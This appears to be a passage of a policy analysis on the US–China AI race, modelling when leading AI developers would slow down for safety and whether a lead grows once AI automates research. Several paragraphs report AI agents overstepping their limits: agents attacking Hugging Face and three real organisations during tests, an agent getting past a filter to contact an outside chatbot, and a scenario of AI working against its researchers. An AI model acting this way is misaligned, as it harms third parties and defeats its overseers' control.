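The risk is 69 percentage points higher in the race than under the common rule, and the share of that difference due to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first cuts the risk by 63 points. If the laboratories already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest cuts it by only another 27 points. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains about 65% of the difference. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the shared hazard matters more than the contest.

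Gan did not measure any of these motives. He assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the competition to produce that result. The 7.5 points are what remains after accounting for impatience and the shared hazard. In the real world, that remainder would also include fear of China. The calculation shows only that domestic competition could explain all of the hurry.

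Gan's companion model gives a rough estimate of how fast a leading country must go to stay ahead of a foreign rival six months behind. The country needs to devote only about 0.85% of its computing power to capability research to stay ahead until the finish. Under a common rule, its laboratories would finish in 69 months if they could ignore foreign countries and in 47 if they had to stay just ahead of the rival. If they raced each other, they would finish in 18. The foreign rival therefore limits how far the country can slow down, but it doesn't explain the 18-month pace.

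The 0.85% figure is probably too low for a real government. It leaves the leader with no margin at the finish, and a government that feared its rival would want one. It also assumes that the laggard relies heavily on copying. The laggard has so much less computing power that its own research would run at only 13% of the leader's full speed, even with equally capable AI. If its research ran at 50% of that speed, the leader would have to use 12.5% of its computing power for capability research to be sure of staying ahead, which is still only a quarter of what the racing laboratories devote to it.

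### Competition inside the leading country

The leading American laboratories are closer in capability to each other than to their Chinese rivals. On Epoch AI's index of AI capability, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since early 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

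These figures count a change even when a company replaces its own leading model, so they overstate how often one company overtook another. Chinese models were at least four months behind on average in every period for which Epoch gives a lag, so most or all of the turnover took place outside China. A company that can expect to hold first place for only a few weeks is in a very tight race, even if its country is half a year ahead.

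A leading company can have several domestic rivals. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first among AI laboratories, followed by OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The highest-ranked Chinese laboratory, Moonshot, was fifth. If every Chinese laboratory had disappeared that month, Anthropic would still have had its three closest competitors.

Suppose, using the formula from Armstrong and colleagues, that the leading American laboratory is 0.2 ahead of its best Chinese rival, with an enmity of 0.8, and 0.05 ahead of its best American rival, with an enmity of 0.2. Each rival limits the leader to a safety level of 0.25. If the lead over the Chinese rival doubles, that rival would allow a safety level of 0.5, but the American rival would still allow only 0.25. The leader therefore cannot use its larger lead over China to be more careful unless its lead over the American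 rival also grows or the enmity between them falls.

If only one laboratory slowed down, it would help only a little. In Gan's domestic model, when one of the three laboratories slows to the pace that a rule binding all three would set, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% under the rule. The laboratory that slowed down would also do better by speeding up again, so it has little reason to keep a promise to hold back.

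Fewer competitors would slow the race. In Gan's model, with the prize held fixed, two laboratories would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53%. Four would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance would be 81%. These figures assume that the total danger at a given level of spending doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds danger, some may spend less, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues also favour mergers between teams in most situations.

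The domestic contest would also end if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead of the others, and each would bear the full effect of its research on the shared danger. In Gan's model, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign laboratories could read the publications too, so the country would give away part of its lead to slow down.

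A common rule would avoid this, but a government would have to impose it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee.

The audits could still make development safer if they lead companies to do more safety research. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power cuts the risk in a race from 75% to 54%. The laboratories reduce the benefit by racing harder in response and putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

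A large lead over China would make it easier for the US government to limit the pace of AI development, because American companies could slow down without being overtaken soon. But the government might not want to do so. Roussel and colleagues point out that the party in power also has to win elections, and that a president with a four-year term may choose short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. Competition law is another obstacle, because rival companies that agree to develop their products more slowly may be breaking it. Gan thinks the law should treat rules on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

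## Can the leader spend its lead on safety and stay ahead?

A leader that slows down for safety gives up part of its lead. Some people who want both safety and American leadership therefore argue for building a bigger lead first and slowing down later. This works only if the lead lasts as long as the safety work takes and the leader is willing to give it up.

### The case for building a lead and spending it

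In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes using the lead for safety during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and improves very fast. He suggests that the United States could delay for six months, and could also move much of its computing power from capability research to alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend. He doubts that a treaty could replace the lead, because either side could secretly break it and reach superintelligence first.

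He also thinks that in a very fast explosion, a lead of only months could be decisive. If so, the United States could lose its whole advantage by delaying six months. Faster AI progress makes each month of caution more useful, but also means giving up more of the lead.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes a similar argument using two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened export controls and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, which gives democracies time to set the rules. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic worries that companies in both countries would then release models without proper testing, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

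Anthropic points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. They don't suggest that a narrow gap is the reason, since American developers were in the same race. In Anthropic's first scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so the United States would not be giving up any of it to work on safety.

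Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to use some of the lead for safety. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for developers to improve their models more slowly without stopping. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, during a test of their hacking skills, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

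He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from such weak models. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the time to fix weaknesses in how companies monitor and contain their models, do alignment research, and develop better tests and ways to see what happens inside a model. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence that it was safe before going further.

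### How much time a lead buys

If the laggard keeps its pace, a six-month pause uses up a six-month lead. Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't change the total delay. At half speed, the lead lasts 12 months, but the leader makes six months of progress in that time, so it has still delayed its progress by only six months. However it spreads the slowdown, the leader can delay a dangerous capability only until the laggard would reach it.

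The American lead of four to nine months in 2026 is therefore too short for the year or two that Amodei wants. He accepts this limit, and Qian quotes him as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them.

A leader can also wait longer before reaching a dangerous capability if it builds its lead by delaying the laggard rather than by speeding itself up. Suppose that the leader would reach the capability in month 24 and the laggard in month 30. The leader can wait until month 30 without falling behind. If it first speeds up and could get there in month 18, its lead doubles to 12 months, but using all of it still takes the leader only to month 30. If the laggard learns from the leader's progress, it may arrive before month 30, and the leader then can't wait as long as it could have without speeding up. If the leader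 instead delays the laggard by six months, both can wait until month 36.

Speeding up first might help because researchers would spend the extra months studying more capable models. But it also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei (2026) concedes about leading companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that being ahead also gives a company more influence on how its rivals treat safety. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set a good example from second place as well.

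Most of Amodei's proposals for widening the lead would hold China back. He wants tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to smuggling and remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks this could widen the lead over the next three to five years. The swarm he fears could arrive within a year, so most of the extra lead might come too late to help.

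#### A laggard that slows down too

If the laggard relies on copying, it slows down when the leader does, as in Gan's scenario. ChinaTalk applies similar reasoning to delayed releases. American laboratories could keep building models at the same speed but wait longer before releasing them. If Chinese laboratories gain about six months by following American ones, and the American laboratories hold back each model for an extra six months, the Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries' best models would then change little. The leader would have more time for testing, but its capabilities would still grow as fast as before.

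The other way is to limit what goes into research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk predicts that this would shrink the United States' lead but not eliminate it. A rough estimate is that each doubling of computing power adds three months of lead, so American laboratories that gave up half of their computing power would eventually lose about three months. A leader nine months ahead could accept that loss much more easily than one four months ahead.

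Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, measures the American advantage in chips instead of months and puts it at about nine to one. A country that pauses loses research time but keeps its chips, which Parrack expects to matter more as AI does more of the research. He considers several ways a slowdown could go wrong. China might pool its computing power when American companies could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and lose it.

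#### How much time safety needs

All this matters less if safety takes many years, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them, so he would pause at once and seek an agreement with China. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mostly about how hard the technical problem is. A lead of 12 to 24 months might be enough if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, nobody has proposed a long enough lead.

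The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario with two endings. A leading American company is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival when its researchers find signs that its newest AI is working against them. In one ending, the company carries on, and AI later kills almost everyone. In the other, it returns to models that people can monitor more easily, and the US government helps it stay ahead by giving it much of its domestic rivals' computing power. In the scenario, a two-month lead is too short for the company to slow down and stay ahead without another advantage, though this is an illustration rather than evidence of what would happen.

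### Two developers and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote soon after Amodei's first essay, examines when a leader would slow down without a government forcing it to. Unlike the one-shot models discussed earlier, in which each side chooses once, the paper's model lets two firms change their speed at any time and respond to each other.

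Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, a race. Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits at any moment. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, can rise as that firm moves further above the threshold. The danger remains during a pause above the threshold, because the existing AI is unsafe until the threshold catches up.

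Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit by a smaller amount, β. The firm weighs current profits against future profits, allowing for the chance that a disaster ends them.

Suppose both firms are at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. They can race, or they can keep to the threshold's speed, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's extra progress cancels part of the gain from its own. Racing also exposes them to the hazard λ, so both firms do better by pacing together if λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β).

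A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress hurts the firm either way. It has reason to slow down alone only if λ is above this amount.

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a permanent race worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising hazard. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½.

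| Effective hazard | With these values | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both race, or both follow the pacing strategy |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Both follow the pacing strategy, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Below the lower cutoff, a firm that races does at least as well as it would in a joint race, whatever its rival does. A joint race is better for each firm than joint pacing, so neither would keep to a slowdown. Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The firms can sustain joint pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

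#### What happens to the lead

In the pacing strategy, the laggard always races. The leader may race for a time, but it can also let the laggard catch up by stopping or, if it is on the threshold, by slowing to the speed at which the threshold moves. The leader is more willing to wait if the laggard can catch up sooner. Once they are level, both wait for safety to catch up if they are not too far ahead of it, and then advance together at the pace of safety.

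The leader therefore uses up its entire lead on safety and does not stay ahead. In return, its rival also slows down once they are level. Whether this is a good bargain depends on the rival actually slowing down, as an example in the paper shows.

The example uses the values in the table, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, so both racing and pacing are possible. The leader is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the laggard has 0.10. If the leader keeps racing, its future profits are worth 0.3448 per unit of profit it earns at the start.

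If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time. During that time, the two countries' progress has offsetting effects on the leader's profit, which is worth 0.1504 in total. If the laggard then keeps racing, the leader races too, which ends its period of safety, and it never regains its lead. The rest of its future is worth 0.1892, discounted to today. The total is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing all along.

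Now suppose the rival slows down once it has caught up. By the same formulas, the rest of the future is worth 0.2195 and the total is 0.3699. The same slowdown by the leader then clearly beats racing, but the leader can't find out whether the rival will slow down until its lead is gone.

Waiting for a rival is also less attractive to a leader that is far ahead. With the values in the example, a leader on the threshold would wait only if its lead was less than about 0.29. With a larger lead, the laggard would take too long to draw level, and the leader would forgo growth in the meantime while its rival raced. Aschenbrenner expects a larger lead to make caution easier, and it does in the models of Armstrong and Roussel and their colleagues, because the leader can be careful and still expect to win. In the model used here, no country can win the race permanently, and the leader benefits from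 slowing down only once its rival slows down too.

The amount of remaining safety work also matters. If the hazard were a constant 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, two level firms would wait for safety only if they were less than about 0.06 above the threshold. If they were further above it, waiting would expose them to the hazard for too long without any growth, so they would keep racing.

This limits how much safety progress the leader can make before its rival catches up. If safety advances half as fast as capability does at full speed, a leader that stops with a six-month lead will be level with its rival after six months, and safety will have made up three months of capability progress. If AI was more than three months above the threshold when the leader stopped, both countries would then have to wait for safety to catch up.

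Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and with a constant hazard of 0.9 the leader would have reason to slow down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as fixed, but a leader could try to raise it by moving staff and chips to safety work. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance from the threshold, a permanent race can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

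#### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

So far, each firm can see its rival's current capability. In another version of the model, each sees it only after a delay, when the rival deploys it. During the delay, a firm that has promised to pace can race unnoticed. By the time its rival finds out, the racing firm has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay, which the rival cannot close because both have the same top speed.

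With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values as before, the firms can sustain joint pacing only if the delay is shorter than about 0.61 units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, the delay must be shorter than about 0.09. When the danger is only moderate, a firm gives up little by cheating, so the other has to notice the cheating almost immediately. Above the upper cutoff, the delay makes no difference because neither firm wants to race.

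Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Amodei's proposed first step would do this by having each leading developer give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same kind of access employees have. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They can help American companies learn of each other's progress sooner, but they don't show either the American or the Chinese government what the other country's laboratories have.

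This version understates the danger of hidden progress because it includes only the danger from deployed AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

#### From firms to states

The model is about firms that maximise profit. Fudenberg and Koh say only that they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government might be more willing than a firm to slow down, because it would count a disaster's harm to its people as well as the lost profits.

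A hostile government, however, may mind its rival's progress almost as much as it values its own. If β is 1.8 instead of 1, the lower cutoff in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the upper one stays at 1. The two sides would gain little by racing together, so even a small danger would make joint pacing better for both, but neither would have more reason than before to slow down alone. Over a wide range of hazards, the outcome would then depend on whether the two sides trust each other.

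States also have more to lose by letting a rival catch up. In the model, a laggard that catches up gains only higher profits. If a government believed it could lose a war by falling behind even briefly, it would be much less willing to spend its entire lead on safety.

### What the American companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the logic of spending a lead on safety, but that logic is weak when competitors include other American companies, because the leading ones are usually too close together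 for the condition to be met.

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped parts of their work that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. It described both steps in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

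OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in training had got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other work that involved tools on its most capable models, including training, testing and running them. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

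Accidents prompted these pauses, not a comfortable lead over China. An AI company whose agents attack other organisations faces lawsuits, lost customers and angry officials, whatever its rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the hazard to the company itself may have been high enough for it to slow down even if its rivals did not. The pauses suggest that a tight race doesn't rule out all restraint. But the August ones lasted only weeks and covered only some of the work, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would give up half a year.

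Amodei's second essay, from November, describes something closer to deliberately spending a lead on safety. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 people from its main capability teams to alignment and safety. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

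Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". He says the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead over China, and almost as long as a model typically holds first place on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic could therefore lose its position at home well before the United States loses its lead, because the country's lead depends on whichever companies are still racing. Google had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

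Amodei therefore wants Congress to require every American developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. The required wait would slow developers less than a pause of the same length, because researchers could keep working with older models. As AI took over more of the research, going without the newest model would delay them more.

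### How large a lead would be enough?

The companies could not commit the United States to a slowdown, and its government did not want one. In September, President Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying that the country had to keep its lead over China and that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reports. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable for what they made, but he too stressed staying ahead. None of the three described the lead as time that the country could use for safety.

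Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei that developers needed to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Amodei ruled out slowing down enough to let China overtake, so even supporters of pacing accepted that the size of the lead limits how much developers can slow down.

Nobody has said how large the lead would have to be before slowing down became acceptable. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard from several people that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, no one had a clear answer, and she concluded that in practice the answer was "the larger, the better". She thinks that much of the fear of China comes from loosely related strengths, and that evidence of an American lead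 does little to calm it. If she is right, a two-year lead might feel as unsafe to American officials as a six-month one.

A government could guard against this by naming in advance the lead at which it would slow down and the safety work it would then do. Without such a commitment, outsiders have little reason to believe that a country building a lead intends to spend it on safety. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who saw no real difference between Amodei's position and the US government's. They took both as attempts to contain China and preserve American dominance.

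## Does a lead grow or shrink once AI does the research?

Suppose the laggard stays six months behind. If AI capability doubles every eight months, the leader's AI is 1.7 times as capable as the laggard's. If it doubles every four months, the leader's AI is 2.8 times as capable, and if it doubles every two months, it is eight times as capable. In each case, the laggard needs six months to reach what the leader can do today.

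When progress speeds up, the same capability gap also becomes a shorter time lead.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month time lead | Time lead of a leader 2.8 times ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 12 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 6 months |
| 2 months | 8 times | 3 months |

AI that improves AI shortens the time capability takes to double, but it doesn't necessarily lengthen the time lead, because the laggard's AI will speed up the laggard's research too. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, capability doubles every six months while people do the research, and progress becomes four times as fast once AI takes over. By the time the laggard has an AI that can do the research, the leader has had one for six months and made two years' worth of progress at the old speed. Its advantage has grown from two times to 16 times, but the laggard is still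 six months behind.

The time lead grows if the leader has more chips to run its AI researchers on. It shrinks through diffusion, when the laggard copies what the leader has found. Whether the lead lasts depends on which effect is stronger.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models both forces in a contest between two economies. A leader has a decisive economic advantage if its strengths reinforce each other so much that the gap keeps widening and the laggard's policies cannot restore the balance in time to matter. The advantage is in income and does not mean that the leader could coerce anyone.

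The model tracks three gaps between leader and laggard: the quality of their technology (*x*), how widely their economies use AI (*z*), and how much hardware they have to run it. The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. While hardware is plentiful and after any head start has faded, the first two gaps change each year as follows:

- change in *x* = λₓ*x* + β*z*
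- change in *z* = λ_z*z* + ρ*x*

Diffusion closes the technology gap if λₓ is negative, but the gap widens if λₓ is positive, because better AI then helps the leader improve its AI faster than the laggard can copy it. β is how much the leader learns from wider use of its AI, and ρ is how much improvements in technology increase that use. λ_z is always negative, because the laggard adopts AI too and the leader's market eventually fills up.

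Suppose both λs are −0.2 and the two gaps are equal. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each gap loses 20% a year to diffusion or saturation and gains 30% from the other, so both grow by 10% a year. If β and ρ are only 0.1, both gaps shrink by 10% a year. In general, when both λs are negative, the gaps widen if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. The leader can then pull away even though each of its advantages would fade on its own. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

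A shortage of hardware changes the condition, because the leader can use only as much AI as its chips can run. Its higher income pays for more chips, which let it use more AI, and wider use improves the technology. The gaps can then widen if βμ is greater than λₓ(λ_h + μ), where μ is how strongly extra income increases the hardware gap and λ_h is the rate at which that gap would otherwise close. If λₓ and λ_h are both −0.2 and μ is 0.1, the gaps can widen when β is above 0.2.

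Scarce chips can therefore protect a leader that can buy more of them, but they can also hold it back. In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ (0.08) is greater than λₓλ_z (about 0.02), so the gaps would widen. With scarce hardware, βμ (0.01) is less than the other side of the condition (0.015), so the gaps slowly close.

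### How often the leader becomes dominant

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. For β and ρ, the range was 0 to 1 because there was no evidence to narrow it. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it received an extra push in technology, use and hardware. The head start is how long this push lasts, not how many months the leader is ahead. With a mid-range push, a six-month head start would make the leader's technology about 28% better than the laggard's.

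Investment moved quickly to wherever it was most productive in half of the simulations and slowly in the other half. Sytsma counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the laggard's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years.

| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment | Gap tends to close, fast investment | Gap tends to close, slow investment |
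|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% | 20% | 22% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% | 21% | 20% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% | 22% | 20% |

In the remaining simulations, the gap tended to widen but did not reach 100-fold, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the laggard. A longer head start had little effect on whether the gap eventually closed, but it made extreme gaps within the 20 years more common.

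The 100-fold gap appeared in 2,024 simulations. In 1,942 of them, or 96%, λₓ was positive, so AI improved AI faster than diffusion could close the gap. The hardware route produced the gap in another 80, and the flywheel in two. The flywheel rarely produces the gap alone because a shortage of chips soon limits growth in AI use. Sytsma's newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the gap of about ten years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. The fastest cases took about three years.

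Dominance emerges in about half of the simulations overall, but that share depends heavily on the range chosen for λₓ. Sytsma drew λₓ uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five eighths of the simulations, or roughly 2,500. About 78% of those ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the roughly 1,500 in which λₓ was negative. A reader who thinks that diffusion will outpace AI's improvement of itself should therefore expect dominance to be rare in this model.

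The model also assumes that copying gets no easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if the laggard caught up faster when it was further behind, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would level off at a very large size. The model further assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human workers in every task. It leaves out loss of control, alliances and war, any of which could end the contest long before the leader was 100 times richer.

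#### What the laggard can do about it

Sytsma tests two policies that the laggard might adopt once the leader's income is five times its own. Denial slows the leader's research and hardware growth. Containment limits how widely the leader can sell and use its AI, for instance through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have appeared.

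| | Weak denial | Medium denial | Strong denial | Strong containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With self-improving AI | 3% | 6% | 12% | 1% |
| Without it | 30% | 68% | 93% | 19% |

Where strong denial failed, it still delayed the 100-fold gap, on average by 1.3 years with self-improving AI and 6.9 years without it. Acting earlier helped most with self-improving AI, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if the laggard started early enough. Without self-improving AI, strong denial worked about equally well at any of the earlier starting points.

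Part of this result follows from how large an effect Sytsma gave the policies. Strong denial lowers λₓ by 0.06, which makes little difference when λₓ is 0.3 or 0.4. The policies also resemble the export controls that the United States, as the leader, was using against China in 2026. Sytsma does not explain how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose such controls on that rival.

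If the general pattern is right, a country that is behind has the most reason to resist while the gap is still small. A widening lead could make that country try harder at first, and discourage it only after resistance had become nearly useless.

### Could software improve itself without more chips?

Much therefore depends on whether λₓ is positive. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all AI research. Better software would then do more research, which would improve the software further, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last. If doubling the research effort more than doubled software efficiency, progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. They conclude from past rates of improvement that this could happen.

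Sytsma summarises estimates that recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. Automation could plausibly make that progress three to six times as fast, cutting the doubling time to between one and two months. A leader six months ahead would then have the equivalent of eight to 64 times its rival's computing power from software alone, compared with twice as much today.

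An AI's capability grows less than proportionally with computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index. An eightfold advantage would be worth about 13.5 points, and a 64-fold one about 27. At the 2026 pace of 14 points a year, a six-month lead that produced either advantage would amount to about one or two years of progress.

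This could slow down because training a new model from scratch takes months and testing new ideas often requires expensive experiments. Eth and Davidson think developers could find ways around both obstacles. According to a LessWrong summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, better algorithms have already made training and experiments more efficient, so AI research could shorten the steps that delay it.

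The length of each cycle matters especially when the lead is short. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. If it takes three months to train a model, test it and put it to work on research, a leader six months ahead completes only two cycles before the laggard reaches the point where the leader started. If a cycle takes two weeks, the leader completes about 13.

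A software explosion would also end once there was little left to improve. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, therefore models the distance to the limits of software, along with the falling value of adding more researchers who work in parallel. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further loops beyond software, in which AI improves the design of chips and then expands their production. Chip production needs factories, so a leader in software would not necessarily lead in chip production too.

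Sytsma bases his upper limit of 0.5 for λₓ on Eth and Davidson's speed-up. He assumes that AI research becomes four times as fast, that half of the gain improves the overall quality of the leader's technology, and that a quarter of that improvement remains an advantage after diffusion. Studies of past progress give some support for the half, but the quarter is a guess. The calculation gives a fixed increase in the leader's growth rate, whereas the model multiplies λₓ by the gap. The model therefore makes the gap grow faster than the speed-up alone would once the leader's technology is more than about 2.7 times as good as the laggard's.

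### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

1. how much extra research effort improves the efficiency of AI software
2. how much more capable AI adds to research effort
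3. how much more efficient software adds to capability

They put the first at about 1, because software efficiency and the resources put into research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on a scale based on Epoch's index. The second must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests an effect smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude increased their productivity about fourfold. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, each point added about 9%. A 15%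 gain per point would have required a more than ninefold increase.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same range, that would be at most about 4% per point.

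But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the engineers' fourfold estimate would exceed it. Research inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

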